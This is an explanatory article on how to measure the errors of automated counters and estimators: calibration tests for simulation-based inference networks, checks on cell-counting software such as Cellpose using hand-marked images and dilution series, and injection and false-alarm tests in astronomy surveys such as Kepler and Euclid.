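Newer tests check more than one kind of region. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) introduced TARP, which picks a random reference point among the possible values and measures the fraction of the network's samples that lie closer to that point than the true value does. Over many simulations, that fraction should be below 10% in a tenth of them, below 20% in a fifth, and so on. TARP can reveal a badly shaped distribution that testing each quantity separately would miss. *Field-level inference under pressure* (2026) used TARP on 1,205 simulations to test four quantities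 together, two of them describing the matter in the universe.

Both kinds of test average over all the values in the simulations, but the real universe has only one value. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, examined what this averaging hides. They trained networks to estimate a number that describes how far the early universe departed from a simple random pattern. They ran the networks on 1,000 simulated universes where that number was exactly zero and compared the results with a conventional statistical calculation.

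The best estimates from the networks and the conventional calculation agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the simplest data. The widths of their error bars agreed on average, but the correlation from one universe to the next was only 0.48. When the researchers gave a network two kinds of data together, its error bars were often too wide, and sometimes wider than with either kind alone, even though it had passed the coverage tests. The network was probably at fault, because extra data shouldn't make an estimate less precise. However, the conventional calculation is a less certain reference for the combined data, because it assumes a bell-shaped spread that those data don't quite have.

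A more targeted test simulates only values close to those the real observation supports. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) stresses that a network that fails this test has a problem even if it passes a test over a wider range. The targeted test doesn't identify the cause.

Newer methods can still be overconfident. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports good coverage on most of its test problems but clear overconfidence on one where much of the data was irrelevant noise. The tests have become routine, and the software package *BayesFlow 2* (2026) draws the calibration plots with a single standard command.

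All of these tests use simulated data, so they can't show whether the simulator resembles the real world. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports good coverage for 16 properties of paired stars over 4,999 simulated systems, but that result holds only under the model that generated them. According to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), networks can become biased or overconfident on data unlike their training simulations, and no method fully solves this when the simulator's structure is wrong. A network trained on simulated cells could pass every coverage test and still give narrow, wrong intervals on real slides that contain debris missing from the simulations. To catch that, a lab has to run the network on real samples whose true values it knows from another source.

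## Counting cells: merged nuclei, thresholds and dilution tests

Labs can test cell counts on samples with known answers, either images that people have marked by hand or a cell suspension diluted by known amounts. The errors these tests reveal depend on how the network turns an image into a number.

### Arrows, stars and density maps

Cellpose gives every pixel three numbers. One is a score for whether the pixel belongs to a cell, and the other two describe an arrow that points towards the middle of that cell. Ordinary software then does the counting:

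1. Keep the pixels whose score is above a threshold.
2. Move each of them along the arrows in small steps.
3. Treat all the pixels that end up in the same place as one cell.
4. Work out which arrows a cell of that shape should have, and discard the cell if the network's arrows differ too much.

The arrows separate cells that touch. Two nuclei pressed together may have no visible gap, but the arrows on either side of the border point to different centres. If the network misses the border, all the arrows lead to one centre and the two nuclei count as one.

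Cellpose-SAM, released in 2025, keeps the arrows but replaces most of the network. Its image-reading part comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general outlining model trained on more than a billion outlines of everyday objects. SAM normally needs a user to point at an object. *Bridging Foundation Models and ASTM Metallurgical Standards for Automated Grain Size Estimation* (2026) explains that Cellpose-SAM drops the part of SAM that responds to such prompts, so it can outline everything in an image without being prompted.

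For each pixel, StarDist (2018) estimates the distance to the edge of its nucleus in a fixed set of directions, usually 32, and joins the resulting points into a polygon. Many pixels in one nucleus produce nearly the same polygon, so the software keeps the best-scoring one and deletes any others that overlap it too much. This works well for round nuclei but badly for long or branching cells, because a straight line from the centre to the edge may pass outside the cell.

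Density maps count cells without outlining them. To make the training data, people put a dot on each cell, and software replaces each dot with a small blurred spot whose pixel values sum to 1. The network learns to produce such a map from an image, and the sum of the map's pixel values is the count. Two overlapping nuclei can blur together and still add 2 to the total, which helps in crowded images. But the map can't be matched to individual cells, and small background values can add cells that aren't there. In an image of a million pixels, a background value of 0.00002 per pixel adds 20 cells.

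### Settings that change the number

The expected diameter matters most in Cellpose's older models, which rescale each image so that a typical cell is 30 pixels across, or a typical nucleus 17. According to Cellpose's *Settings*, a diameter that is too small can split cells, and one that is too large can merge them. Published accuracy scores may not include errors caused by a wrong diameter. In most of the tests in *Cellpose3*, the researchers rescaled each image using the true average diameter, assuming that users know the size of their cells.

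The current Cellpose models were trained on cells between 7.5 and 120 pixels across, so most users don't need to change the diameter setting. Cellpose's *Models* warns that with a model retrained on a user's own images, cells should still be about the same size as those in the training set.

Two thresholds also change the count. Lowering the score threshold adds dim cells, and raising the limit on mismatched arrows keeps more oddly shaped outlines. Cellpose's *FAQ* advises users to run the software, look at the results and adjust. In *Robust consensus nuclear and cell segmentation*, the researchers ran Cellpose with expected diameters of 6 and 10 pixels, then moved both thresholds to get more nuclei until five sample outputs looked right.

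Adjusting the threshold by eye is a reasonable way to start, but the lab should then use the same settings for every condition. If it loosens the threshold for faint treated images and not for controls, a difference in counts may come from the settings rather than the treatment. A minimum size, which removes specks, needs similar care. Dying nuclei often shrink, so a drug that kills cells may push some nuclei below the limit.

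In small fields, the way border cells are counted can change the total a great deal. If a square field is 200 micrometres wide and the cells are 20 micrometres across, counting every cell that touches the field includes cells centred up to 10 micrometres outside it. The effective area is then 220 × 220 micrometres, and the count is 21% too high. Counting only complete cells reduces the effective area to 180 × 180 micrometres and makes the count 19% too low. The usual solution is to include cells that cross two adjacent edges and exclude cells that touch the other two.

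*CountAnywhere* (Yang, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a web app that uses this rule to count cells in smartphone photographs of a hemocytometer, a glass chamber with a ruled grid. The app crops each photograph slightly outside the 1 mm counting square so that cells on the border are still whole when it outlines them. Swapping the included and excluded edges changed the total over 43 squares by only 0.7%.

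The model version is a setting too. According to Cellpose's June 2026 release notes, the updated Cellpose-SAM draws fewer false outlines in low-contrast regions. A lab that upgrades halfway through a study could therefore see its counts fall even if the cells haven't changed.

### What each error looks like

An overlay of the outlines on the original image shows most errors to anyone who looks.

| Error | In the overlay | Effect on the count |
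|---|---|---|
| Merging | One outline around two nuclei, often with a waist and about twice the usual area | Too low, especially in crowded images |
| Splitting | A line across a single cell where the image shows no border | Too high |
| Debris | Small or ragged outlines on specks, bubbles or dust | Too high, most noticeably in sparse images |
| Poor focus | Blurred cells with no outline | Too low |
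| New stain or microscope | Whole groups of similar cells with no outline, or outlines on empty background | Either direction |

Merging alone can ruin a count. *MCount* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts bacterial colonies, which often grow into one another on crowded plates, by fitting circles to the outline of each clump to estimate how many colonies it contains. Its average error on 960 images was 4%, compared with 17%, 34% and 50% for three older programs. The team developed the software and the test set together, so the gap may be smaller on other plates.

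Splitting is common in cells with irregular shapes. *Cardiac cell networks segmentation via hybrid strategies* reports that Cellpose often breaks networks of heart muscle cells into fragments, which people then have to join by hand.

A histogram of outline areas can reveal merging and splitting without hand counts. Merged pairs tend to form a second peak at about twice the usual area, and fragments form one near zero. The histogram won't reveal missed cells, since they have no outline to measure.

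Software can also check the focus before counting. Yang and colleagues measured the width of the hemocytometer's grid lines in each photograph. The lines were at most 8.5 micrometres wide in the 43 sharp images and at least 9.8 in the 5 blurred ones, so the app warns the user when the width exceeds 9 micrometres. All five blurred images came from one session with one type of cell, so the cutoff may need adjusting for other sessions or cell types.

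### Thirteen networks on the same nuclei

Mohammed, Fonder and colleagues (2025), in *CellFMCount*, assembled 3,023 fluorescence images of rat and mouse nerve-cell precursors. Students marked about 431,000 cells with dots, and a graduate student reviewed the undergraduates' work. For the main comparison, they used the 1,373 images of cells stained with DAPI, a dye that makes every nucleus glow. They trained on 80% of these images and tested on the other 275, which each contained 10 to 2,126 cells.

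Four of the networks output only a count. Eight produce density maps, including three designed for counting people in crowds and the researchers' own SAM-Counter, which adds a density map to SAM's image-reading part. IDCC-SAM uses SAM without training on cells. The table shows the average size of the error in cells per image and the share of images where the network's count was within 5% of the true count.

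| Network | Type | All images | Up to 250 cells | More than 500 cells | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | number only | 63.5 | 22.8 | 256.8 | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | number only | 61.7 | 25.9 | 213.0 | 12% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | number only | 41.8 | 14.5 | 167.8 | 19% |
| VGG-16 | number only | 38.2 | 13.7 | 144.9 | 25% |
| MCNN | crowd density map | 42.3 | 15.8 | 168.8 | 25% |
| MAN | crowd density map | 27.7 | 7.3 | 124.5 | 43% |
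| CSRNet | crowd density map | 27.5 | 7.7 | 120.0 | 39% |
| SAU-Net | cell density map | 42.0 | 17.6 | 154.8 | 23% |
| C-FCRN+Aux | cell density map | 37.5 | 10.3 | 169.3 | 34% |
| Count-ception | cell density map | 34.8 | 11.5 | 144.5 | 35% |
| FCRN-A | cell density map | 32.0 | 10.5 | 128.8 | 32% |
| SAM-Counter | density map with SAM | 22.1 | 9.2 | 82.3 | 49% |
| IDCC-SAM | SAM, untrained on cells | 211.7 | 45.1 | 1,025.8 | 3% |

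Even the best network overall, SAM-Counter, was more than 5% off on half the images. The 43 images with more than 500 cells make up 16% of the test set but account for 58% of its total error. Two of the crowd counters were more accurate on images with up to 250 cells, so a lab with sparse images would choose one of them over SAM-Counter.

Image size may explain part of SAM-Counter's lead. Mohammed and colleagues shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels for the comparison, although SAM takes 1,024 × 1,024 images. At the smaller size, the most crowded test image has about 24 pixels per cell, while the blurred spot for each cell in the training maps covers 25.

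Neither Cellpose nor StarDist was among the thirteen. Training them requires outlines, and the data set has only dots, so the comparison can't show whether outlining or density maps work better.

### A new stain, a new camera

SAM-Counter was trained only on DAPI images. When Mohammed and colleagues also ran it on images with two other dyes, which light up only cells that carry a chosen marker, its average error rose from 22 cells to 606.

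That error is larger than the number of cells in any image with these dyes in the data set, which average 27 cells and never exceed 383. Always reporting zero would give an average error of about 27. If the test images were typical, SAM-Counter must have reported around 600 cells per image. Some of the markers light up whole cell bodies and their long extensions, and the network probably counted pieces of these as nuclei.

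A general outlining model can err just as badly in the other direction, undercounting cells in a new kind of picture. Yang and colleagues ran the standard Cellpose-SAM on smartphone photographs of hemocytometers holding five types of cell. It found 32% of the cells, with a purity of 82%. Dividing completeness by purity gives a count 0.39 times the true one, which matches the 61% undercount they measured. Completeness was only 13% for HEK293, a widely used human cell line.

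In one cell type, the model found the dead cells, which the dye had darkened, but missed many of the bright living ones. Its outlines would therefore give too low a percentage of living cells as well as too low a count.

Retraining on 62 photographed squares with 4,306 cells raised completeness to 98% and purity to 95%, and left the total count 3.6% too high. Five squares with about 365 cells were nearly enough to achieve this, so fixing a poor first result on new images takes fairly little labelled data. However, the test photographs came from the same samples and sessions as the training ones, so they don't test how the retrained model handles a fresh batch of cells. People also made the reference outlines by correcting an earlier model's drafts, and they could easily have overlooked cells that both models missed.

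### General multimodal models with microscope images

*Large Language Model Agents Enable Autonomous Design and Image Analysis* (Nguyen, Shakil and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on a very easy counting task. Each image showed a tiny well, and the model had to say whether it held no bead, one bead or several. Labs use beads 15 micrometres across as stand-ins for cells. When asked directly, the models were right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

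Accuracy rose above 92% when the researchers had the models describe each image in words, then trained a simple classifier on the descriptions and images together. But they had added altered copies of images to the dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. If copies of the same image ended up in both sets, the 92% is too high. The models tested have between 4 and 11 billion parameters. Large current models count up to four clear dots almost perfectly, so they would probably do much better on this task.

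Using the general model only to classify objects is more promising, and this also fits the Micro-OD results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model cascades enable zero-shot microscopy image analysis for cell therapy manufacturing*, used SAM to outline every object in images of T cells, a type of immune cell. Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified each object as a living cell, a dead cell or something else. On three further sets of images, the estimated share of living cells differed from reference values based on laboratory stains by less than 10 percentage points on average.

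Their main set of checked images can't be used to measure how many cells the method missed, because people labelled only the objects that SAM had already outlined. Any cell without an outline was also missing from the reference.

### Diluting by known amounts

Marking images by hand takes time, and people disagree about the marks. The second part of the cell-counting standard, ISO 20391, describes a way to test a counter without knowing the true count. If a lab dilutes a sample to half its strength, the count should fall by half, whatever the starting count.

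Richards, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the suitability of cell counting methods during different stages*, show what the test involves. The team, from the company Thermo Fisher Scientific and NIST, compared three automated counters on T cells and other blood cells. They diluted each sample to five known strengths and made three separate tubes at each strength. They numbered the tubes at random and counted every tube three times on each instrument. A lab then analyses the counts as follows:

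1. Plot the counts against the dilution fraction, which is 1 for the undiluted stock.
2. Fit a straight line through zero, count = slope × fraction. The slope estimates the count in the undiluted stock.
3. Fit a flexible curve to the same points and measure how far it lies from the line. The standard calls a summary of this distance the proportionality index, and a lower value is better.
4. Calculate the scatter among repeated counts as a percentage of their average.

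NIST offers a free tool, COMET, that does these calculations.

The repeats have to include new tubes and newly loaded slides, not just reruns of the network on the same image. If cells land at random, a field that averages 40 cells will vary by about √40, or 6 cells (16%), from one loading to the next, even with a perfect counter. The percentage is larger at lower counts, so the weakest dilutions need more fields.

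#### Twenty marks on the slide

Suppose the undiluted stock has 400 cells per field. Counter A finds every cell but also counts 20 scratches on the slide, which are there at every dilution. Counter B ignores the scratches but finds only 85% of the cells. Leaving out random scatter, they give:

| Dilution fraction | True cells | Counter A | A ÷ fraction | Counter B | B ÷ fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
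| 1 | 400 | 420 | 420 | 340 | 340 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 320 | 427 | 255 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 220 | 440 | 170 | 340 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 120 | 480 | 85 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 60 | 600 | 34 | 340 |

If a counter is proportional, its count divided by the dilution fraction is the same at every dilution. For Counter A, this value rises from 420 in the stock to 600 in the most dilute sample. Counter A counted 420 cells in the stock and 60 in the most dilute sample, a sevenfold difference where the true difference is tenfold. The best-fit line through zero has a slope of 428, so it predicts 428 and 43 cells for those two samples.

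The commonly quoted R², which measures how closely the points follow the line, is 0.993 for counter A. Richards and colleagues similarly found R² above 0.9 for every instrument and sample, including combinations that scored poorly on the proportionality index. The index is better at detecting poor proportionality because it measures consistent departure from the line.

Parratt, Newton and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement quality metrics to improve absolute microbial cell counting*, calculate a version of the index on logarithms, so that a gap of 10 cells matters more at 40 cells than at 400:

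index = average of | ln(line's prediction) − ln(curve's prediction) |

When the line is also fitted on logarithms and the curve passes through every point, the index for counter A is about 0.11, so its readings are typically 11% away from proportional. The index for counter B is 0.

Merged nuclei produce a similar pattern. Fewer cells touch in a diluted sample, so the count divided by the fraction rises as the lab dilutes. This rise levels off once few cells touch, whereas fixed marks make it climb ever faster. A blank slide distinguishes the two causes, because counter A reads 20 on it and a counter that only merges cells reads 0. Hand counts can fail the dilution test too, as Yang and colleagues found when their hemocytometer counts drifted downwards as the cells became denser.

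#### Beads, dyes and blanks in real series

Labs often attach magnetic beads to T cells to isolate them. Richards and colleagues tested three instruments that all performed acceptably on T cells without beads. On cells with beads, one instrument's counts were clearly less proportional to dilution than the others', perhaps because the beads disturbed the flow of liquid through its cassette. Another's counts stayed proportional, but it reported far too few living cells, probably because it counted dark beads as dead cells. An instrument that passes a dilution test on one kind of sample may therefore be unreliable on another.

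Parratt and colleagues at NIST diluted *E. coli* over a 40-fold range, because bacterial samples vary so widely. One instrument's total count was proportional to the dilution, but its count of living cells, which relied on a fluorescent dye, consistently was not. Another method's measurements of living cells in the same samples were more proportional. Parratt and colleagues concluded that the staining caused the error, probably because the ratio of dye to cells changed with dilution.

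They also separated the scatter into differences between days, between tubes and between repeated readings of one tube. If the tubes differ most, a lab gains more by preparing extra tubes than by rereading each one. Another of their instruments began to give unexpectedly high counts for blank samples partway through an experiment, so they subtracted the blank count from the sample counts. They caution that this subtraction can change the index considerably when the weakest sample's count is close to the blank's.

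A dilution series can also help a lab choose settings. *Validation of an automated total and viable cell counting for GMP-compliant production* describes counting four batches of bone-marrow cells at five dilutions, with an automated counter and by hand, to find suitable limits for cell diameter and roundness.

### What proportional counters can still get wrong

Counter B passes the dilution test, with a line through every point and an index of 0, even though its counts are 15% too low at every dilution. A counter that split every cell in two would also pass, while reporting double the true number. The test measures consistency between dilutions, so it can't detect an error that multiplies every count by the same factor.

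Richards and colleagues' data show this problem. With T cells, each of the three instruments gave a significantly different estimate of the same stock, with or without beads. At most one of them can be right, and the dilution series can't show which, if any. Certified reference cells could show this, but Parratt and colleagues point out that the cells would need a separate certified value for each definition of a cell, such as "able to form a colony" or "has an intact membrane".

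Debris can also go undetected in a dilution test. Unlike scratches on the slide, fragments of dead cells float in the sample and become rarer as the lab dilutes it. If the counter marks one fragment as a cell for every ten real cells, its counts are 10% too high at every dilution but still proportional to the concentration.

Dilution changes how many cells there are and how crowded they are, but not what each cell looks like, so it can't show whether a counter misses more of the cells that a drug has altered. The test also requires cells in suspension, so for tissue sections a lab has to rely on marked images at different densities.

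### Absolute numbers and ratios

A biologist who needs the absolute number, such as the dose of cells for a patient, should run the dilution series first, because no single correction factor can correct a counter like A. If the counter is proportional, the lab can then set the scale with a checked sample. For counter B, this would show 340 marks for every 400 cells, so the lab would divide later counts by 0.85. A second counter that works on a different principle is a useful check, since it is less likely to make the same mistakes. Parratt and colleagues' three total counts, two from electrical measurements and one from fluorescence, agreed fairly well, but all three could still have included other particles the size of bacteria. A concentration also depends on the volume counted and the dilution, so an error in either causes an error in the concentration.

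If only a ratio matters, such as treated against untreated, the 15% error cancels as long as it is the same in both conditions. The biologist needs a blank, a dilution series that covers the whole range of densities in the experiment, and the same settings and model version throughout. The biologist also needs checked images from both conditions, because the dilution series doesn't show whether the error differs between them. If the counter finds 85% of untreated cells but only 70% of treated ones, a drug with no effect on the number of cells appears to remove 18% of them.

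## Counting objects in the sky: planted sources and false alarms

Astronomers measure the errors of counting software by adding artificial objects to real data, and by rearranging real data so that any detection must be false. They can't change the number of galaxies in the sky by known amounts, as a lab can when it dilutes a sample of cells. Marking objects by hand to find the true number doesn't work well either, because people miss many of the same faint and overlapping objects as the software.

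### Why there is no true count

Every telescope image contains noise, so detection software usually accepts only spots that stand out by at least five times the typical noise. As a result, the catalogue leaves out fainter objects.

Catalogues also lose objects in crowded fields. The first data from the Rubin Observatory included 47 Tucanae, a dense star cluster. Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1*, report that the software often ran out of memory or time there and skipped the step that separates overlapping stars, which left large gaps in the catalogue. Measuring brightness wherever something had changed between images yielded about three times as many likely cluster members.

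Noise also changes the count of objects near the brightness limit. Suppose 1,000 galaxies are slightly brighter than the limit and 1,500 are slightly fainter, since faint galaxies usually outnumber bright ones. If noise pushes 20% of each group across the limit, the survey loses 200 galaxies and gains 300, so it counts 1,100 instead of 1,000. The 300 it gains all look brighter than they are. This effect is called Eddington bias, after the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who published a correction for it in 1913. More images of the same depth would not remove it, because the faint galaxies would still outnumber the bright ones.

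### Planting artificial objects

An injection test measures completeness by planting artificial objects in real data:

1. Make a list of artificial stars or galaxies with known positions, brightnesses and sizes, including some that should be too faint to find.
2. Add them to real images, with the same blur that the atmosphere and telescope give to real objects.
3. Run the detection software with exactly the settings used for the survey.
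4. Match the detections to the planted positions.
5. For each range of brightness and size, divide the number recovered by the number planted. This is the completeness in that range.
6. Divide the real count in each range by its completeness.

The example below has three ranges of brightness, and for simplicity it ignores false detections and Eddington bias.

| Range | Planted | Recovered | Completeness | Real detections | Corrected count |
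|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1,000 | 980 | 98% | 490 | 500 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 800 | 1,000 |
| Faint | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 600 | 2,000 |

The corrected total is 3,500. Dividing 1,890 by the average completeness, 69%, would give only about 2,730, because the artificial objects were spread evenly over the three ranges and the real ones weren't. The corrected count for the faint row is also sensitive to errors in its completeness. If the true completeness were 25%, the count would be 2,400 instead of 2,000, so astronomers often leave out ranges where the software finds only a small share of the objects.

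Rubin's processing software includes a package for this test. According to *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026), it draws artificial sources from a list, adds them to an image and writes a new list recording whether each was added successfully. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues used the package to test the search for things that change, such as exploding stars, in which software subtracts a reference image from each new one. The software found half of the artificial sources whose signal was about 5.07 times the noise, and more than 95% of those above 6 times. With a detection threshold of 5, finding half at about that level is expected, because noise is as likely to push a source at the threshold above it as below it.

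*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used the same package to plant 89,570 points resembling supernovae, and the software recovered 51,550 of them (58%). This rate depends on how many faint sources the researchers chose to plant, so it can't be compared with another survey's. They covered at most about 2% of a detector with artificial sources, because planting too many would have made the image more crowded than the real sky.

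Correcting for completeness alone doesn't remove Eddington bias and can make it worse. In the earlier example, the survey found 800 of the 1,000 galaxies above the limit, so dividing its count of 1,100 by 0.8 gives 1,375 instead of the true 1,000. The astronomer has to plant galaxies above and below the limit in realistic proportions, then compare the number that appear above it with the number that are actually above it. Planting 1,000 galaxies above the limit and 1,500 below it would yield 1,100 that appear above it, so the astronomer would divide the survey's count by 1.1. The real proportions are part of what the survey is meant to measure, so astronomers can start with a guess, correct the counts, plant a new set based on the corrected counts and repeat until the counts stop changing.

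### When planted objects are easier to find than real ones

Artificial objects are usually simpler than real ones. A planted galaxy may be a smooth ellipse, while a real one can have spiral arms, clumps and dust. If the software finds the simple version more easily, the measured completeness is too high and the corrected count is too low.

Rubin's early data show how much this can matter for a neural network. In a random sample of detections from the subtracted images, 35 members of the team found about nine artefacts for every real object, mostly around bright stars. A network scores each detection to filter the artefacts out. On its test set, its purity and completeness were both about 98%. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues then measured how many real objects it kept with a cutoff of 0.5:

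| Real objects | Number checked | Kept by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and other Solar System bodies | 5,988 | 93.5% |
| Transients, such as exploding stars | 99 | 73.7% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% |

The network rejected almost every variable star because, for technical reasons, the team could not include artificial ones in its training set. An injection test that planted only exploding stars would not have revealed this. The team plans to train later versions on a more representative range of objects.

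The positions of planted objects matter too. *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification* (2025) compared networks trained on sources planted at random with networks trained on sources planted near galaxies, where supernovae occur. The networks trained on sources near galaxies found more real transients but also produced more false positives. In Rubin's tests, the measured brightness of planted sources was accurate on empty sky, but inside galaxies it was off by about a fifth of the stated error bar on average. Some of the galaxy's light probably leaked into the measurement.

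Real objects with known identities provide a separate check. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) examined early alerts from the Rubin observatory, which sends them when something in the sky changes. The alerts were for stars that older catalogues list as RR Lyrae, a type that pulsates in less than about a day. Of 40 alerts, the sorting service ALeRCE put 28 in the right broad category and another service, Lasair, put 17. Lasair misclassified most of the others as active galaxies, which have a bright, feeding black hole at the centre. The sample is small, and ALeRCE had not yet switched on the classifier that uses changes in brightness over time. Sorting matters because Rubin should eventually send about 10 million alerts a night, and *Identifying Transient Hosts in LSST's Deep Drilling Fields with Galaxy Catalogues* (2025) warns that many may not be real objects.

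### Kepler's planets and false alarms

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly at regular intervals, and each pass is called a transit. Kepler's software searched for repeated dips and found 32,534 signals. A program called the Robovetter then accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates. The Robovetter applies a fixed series of tests rather than a neural network, but the method for measuring its errors would work for any automatic classifier.

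Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, measured both kinds of error. To see how many planets the Robovetter missed, they used artificial transits planted in the data from 146,294 stars. The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of the planted signals that the search software had found.

That percentage covers only the second step, vetting. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) separates detection completeness, the share of planted planets that the search finds, from vetting completeness, the share of those that the Robovetter accepts. A full correction multiplies the two. If the search found 60% of the planets of some type and the Robovetter accepted 85% of those, the catalogue would contain 51% of the planets of that type.

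#### Data with no planets in them

To count false alarms, Thompson and colleagues needed data with realistic noise but no planets, and made it in two ways. They inverted the record of each star's brightness, so that every dip became a bump. The search looks only for dips, so it no longer finds real transits, but noise that goes up and down about equally still triggers it. They also scrambled the record by putting the fourth year of data first, then the third, the second and the first. Real transits then no longer repeat at regular intervals, but most of the instrument's short-term faults remain.

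Removing stars with known candidates or eclipsing companions left 28,735 false signals from the two methods combined. The Robovetter accepted 119 of them (0.4%).

They used this to estimate purity, which they call reliability. If the Robovetter rejects a share E of noise signals, and it rejected F signals in the real data, then the real data contained about F ÷ E noise signals, and the difference between that number and F slipped through:

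purity = 1 − (F ÷ E − F) ÷ number of candidates

For the whole catalogue, F is 32,534 − 4,034 = 28,500 and E is 0.9959. About 119 of the 4,034 candidates (3%) are noise, so purity is 97%.

Purity was much lower, about 37%, for weak signals that repeat every 200 to 500 days, the range that includes planets with orbits like Earth's. The Robovetter accepted 1.2% of the false signals in this group, three times the overall rate, but the main reason for the low purity is that a larger share of the signals were false. The Robovetter rejected about fifty signals here for every one it accepted, compared with about seven in the whole catalogue.

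Purity in this group also depends on how the researchers made the false alarms. It is 24% with inverted data alone and 51% with scrambled data alone. Inversion reproduces some image artefacts that recur about once per orbit of the spacecraft, every 372 days, and are hard to reject. Scrambling produces too few of these artefacts, but inversion can't reproduce the sudden drops in a pixel's sensitivity after a cosmic ray hits it. Thompson and colleagues think the true purity probably lies between the two figures.

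The estimate may still be too favourable, because the team also used the inverted and scrambled data to help set the Robovetter's thresholds. A biologist who tuned a cell counter on the same sample used to check it would have the same problem. Two more scrambled versions of the data, which were ready too late for the paper, could provide a fresher test. The purity figures also cover only false alarms caused by noise. Inversion and scrambling don't measure how often a pair of stars that eclipse each other is mistaken for a planet.

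#### Correcting the number of planets

As with cells, the corrected number of planets is the number of candidates multiplied by purity and divided by completeness. For weak, long-period signals around stars fairly similar to the Sun, purity was about 50% and the Robovetter's completeness was 77%. A hundred candidates would therefore imply about 65 real planets among the signals that the search found. This figure does not include planets that the search missed.

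Leaving out the purity correction can change the scientific conclusion. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the estimated frequency of small planets in Earth-like orbits changed by a factor of about ten, depending on whether a few candidates were real. For this reason, *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) argues for applying both corrections.

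Thompson and colleagues also checked whether the corrected count depended on how strict the Robovetter was. The Robovetter scores each signal by how securely it passes the tests. Among weak, long-period signals, accepting only those that scored above 0.6 raised purity to 85% and lowered completeness to just above 50%. The raw number of candidates changed a lot with the cutoff, but the corrected number stayed within about one standard deviation. Any lab with a scoring network can repeat this check by varying its threshold. If the corrected count drifts steadily as the threshold changes, at least one of the corrections is wrong.

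These measurements apply only to the version of the software they were made with. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) found that completeness varied significantly between versions and says that each catalogue's completeness needs to be measured for the version that produced it.

### One hundred lenses among a million galaxies

Kepler's weak signals show what happens when false signals greatly outnumber real ones. The problem is even more severe for strong gravitational lenses, because they are so rare. Suppose a survey has one million galaxies, of which 100 are lenses. A network has 90% completeness and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary galaxies:

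- It finds 90 of the 100 lenses.
- It flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 galaxies, which is about 1,000.
- Its purity is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%.

This network classifies 99.9% of the galaxies correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly but find no lenses. To reach a purity of 50%, the network would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, one-eleventh of its current rate.

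Subtracting the expected number of false positives doesn't give a reliable count of lenses. If the lab knows the false-positive rate only to within 10%, the number of false positives could be anywhere from 900 to 1,100. Subtracting that from the 1,090 flagged images gives an estimate between minus 10 and 190 lenses. People have to look at the flagged images, which is easy with 1,090 but would be much harder with the roughly 109,000 expected from 100 million galaxies.

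### Euclid's search for lenses

This problem arose in the first survey data from the European space telescope Euclid, which cover 63 square degrees of sky. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which networks, volunteers and experts each reduced the number of images.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All sources in the data release | 29,767,644 |
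| Sources bright enough to search, after removing stars and artefacts | 1,086,556 |
| High-scoring images from the networks, shown to volunteers | 78,214 |
| Images shown to experts | 7,362 |
| Graded as probable or confident lenses | 497 |

Five networks ranked the galaxies. The best one, Zoobot, was first trained to answer questions about the shapes of real galaxies. Its top 1,000 images included 143 or 163 likely lenses (the paper gives both figures), roughly 200 times the rate in random images. In an earlier test, networks trained only on simulated images found simulated lenses well but did far worse on real images, so the Euclid team painted simulated lenses onto pictures of real galaxies for training.

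About 1,800 volunteers then looked at the high-scoring images. Roughly one image in ten was a test with a known answer, often a simulated lens, and the volunteer got immediate feedback. The software used these tests to measure each person's completeness and false-positive rate and weight their votes. Each new image started with odds of about 1 to 2,000 that it contained a lens. If a volunteer gets 90% of known lenses and 90% of known non-lenses right, their vote for a lens multiplies the odds by 9. Four such votes bring the odds to 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. A new volunteer's vote has no effect until they have classified some test images.

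The experts saw 2,650 images because volunteers had picked them out, and another 4,712 because a network had ranked them in its top 1,000. Ten experts graded each image, and they judged 250 to be confident lenses and 247 to be probable ones. Volunteers had rejected 8 of these 497.

Even the final grade is a matter of judgment. Software then tried to model each candidate as a real lens, with a background galaxy and a plausible mass in front of it. It produced a usable model for 374 candidates, and the researchers judged from these models that 59 (16%) were probably not lenses.

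#### How many lenses the search missed

The volunteers also looked at 40,000 images chosen at random, regardless of the networks' scores. These images served as a checked sample for the networks. Experts graded 31 of them as probable or confident lenses, and the networks had prioritised 21 of those. Walmsley and colleagues estimate from this that the networks' completeness was 66%. They also scaled up the rate of lenses in the random images to estimate that the whole sample contained about 837 lenses, of which the search found about 500, or 60%.

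Both estimates depend on the same 31 lenses, of which 21 were found, so the 95% interval for completeness is about 50% to 81%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many random images, and only about one in 1,300 contains a lens.

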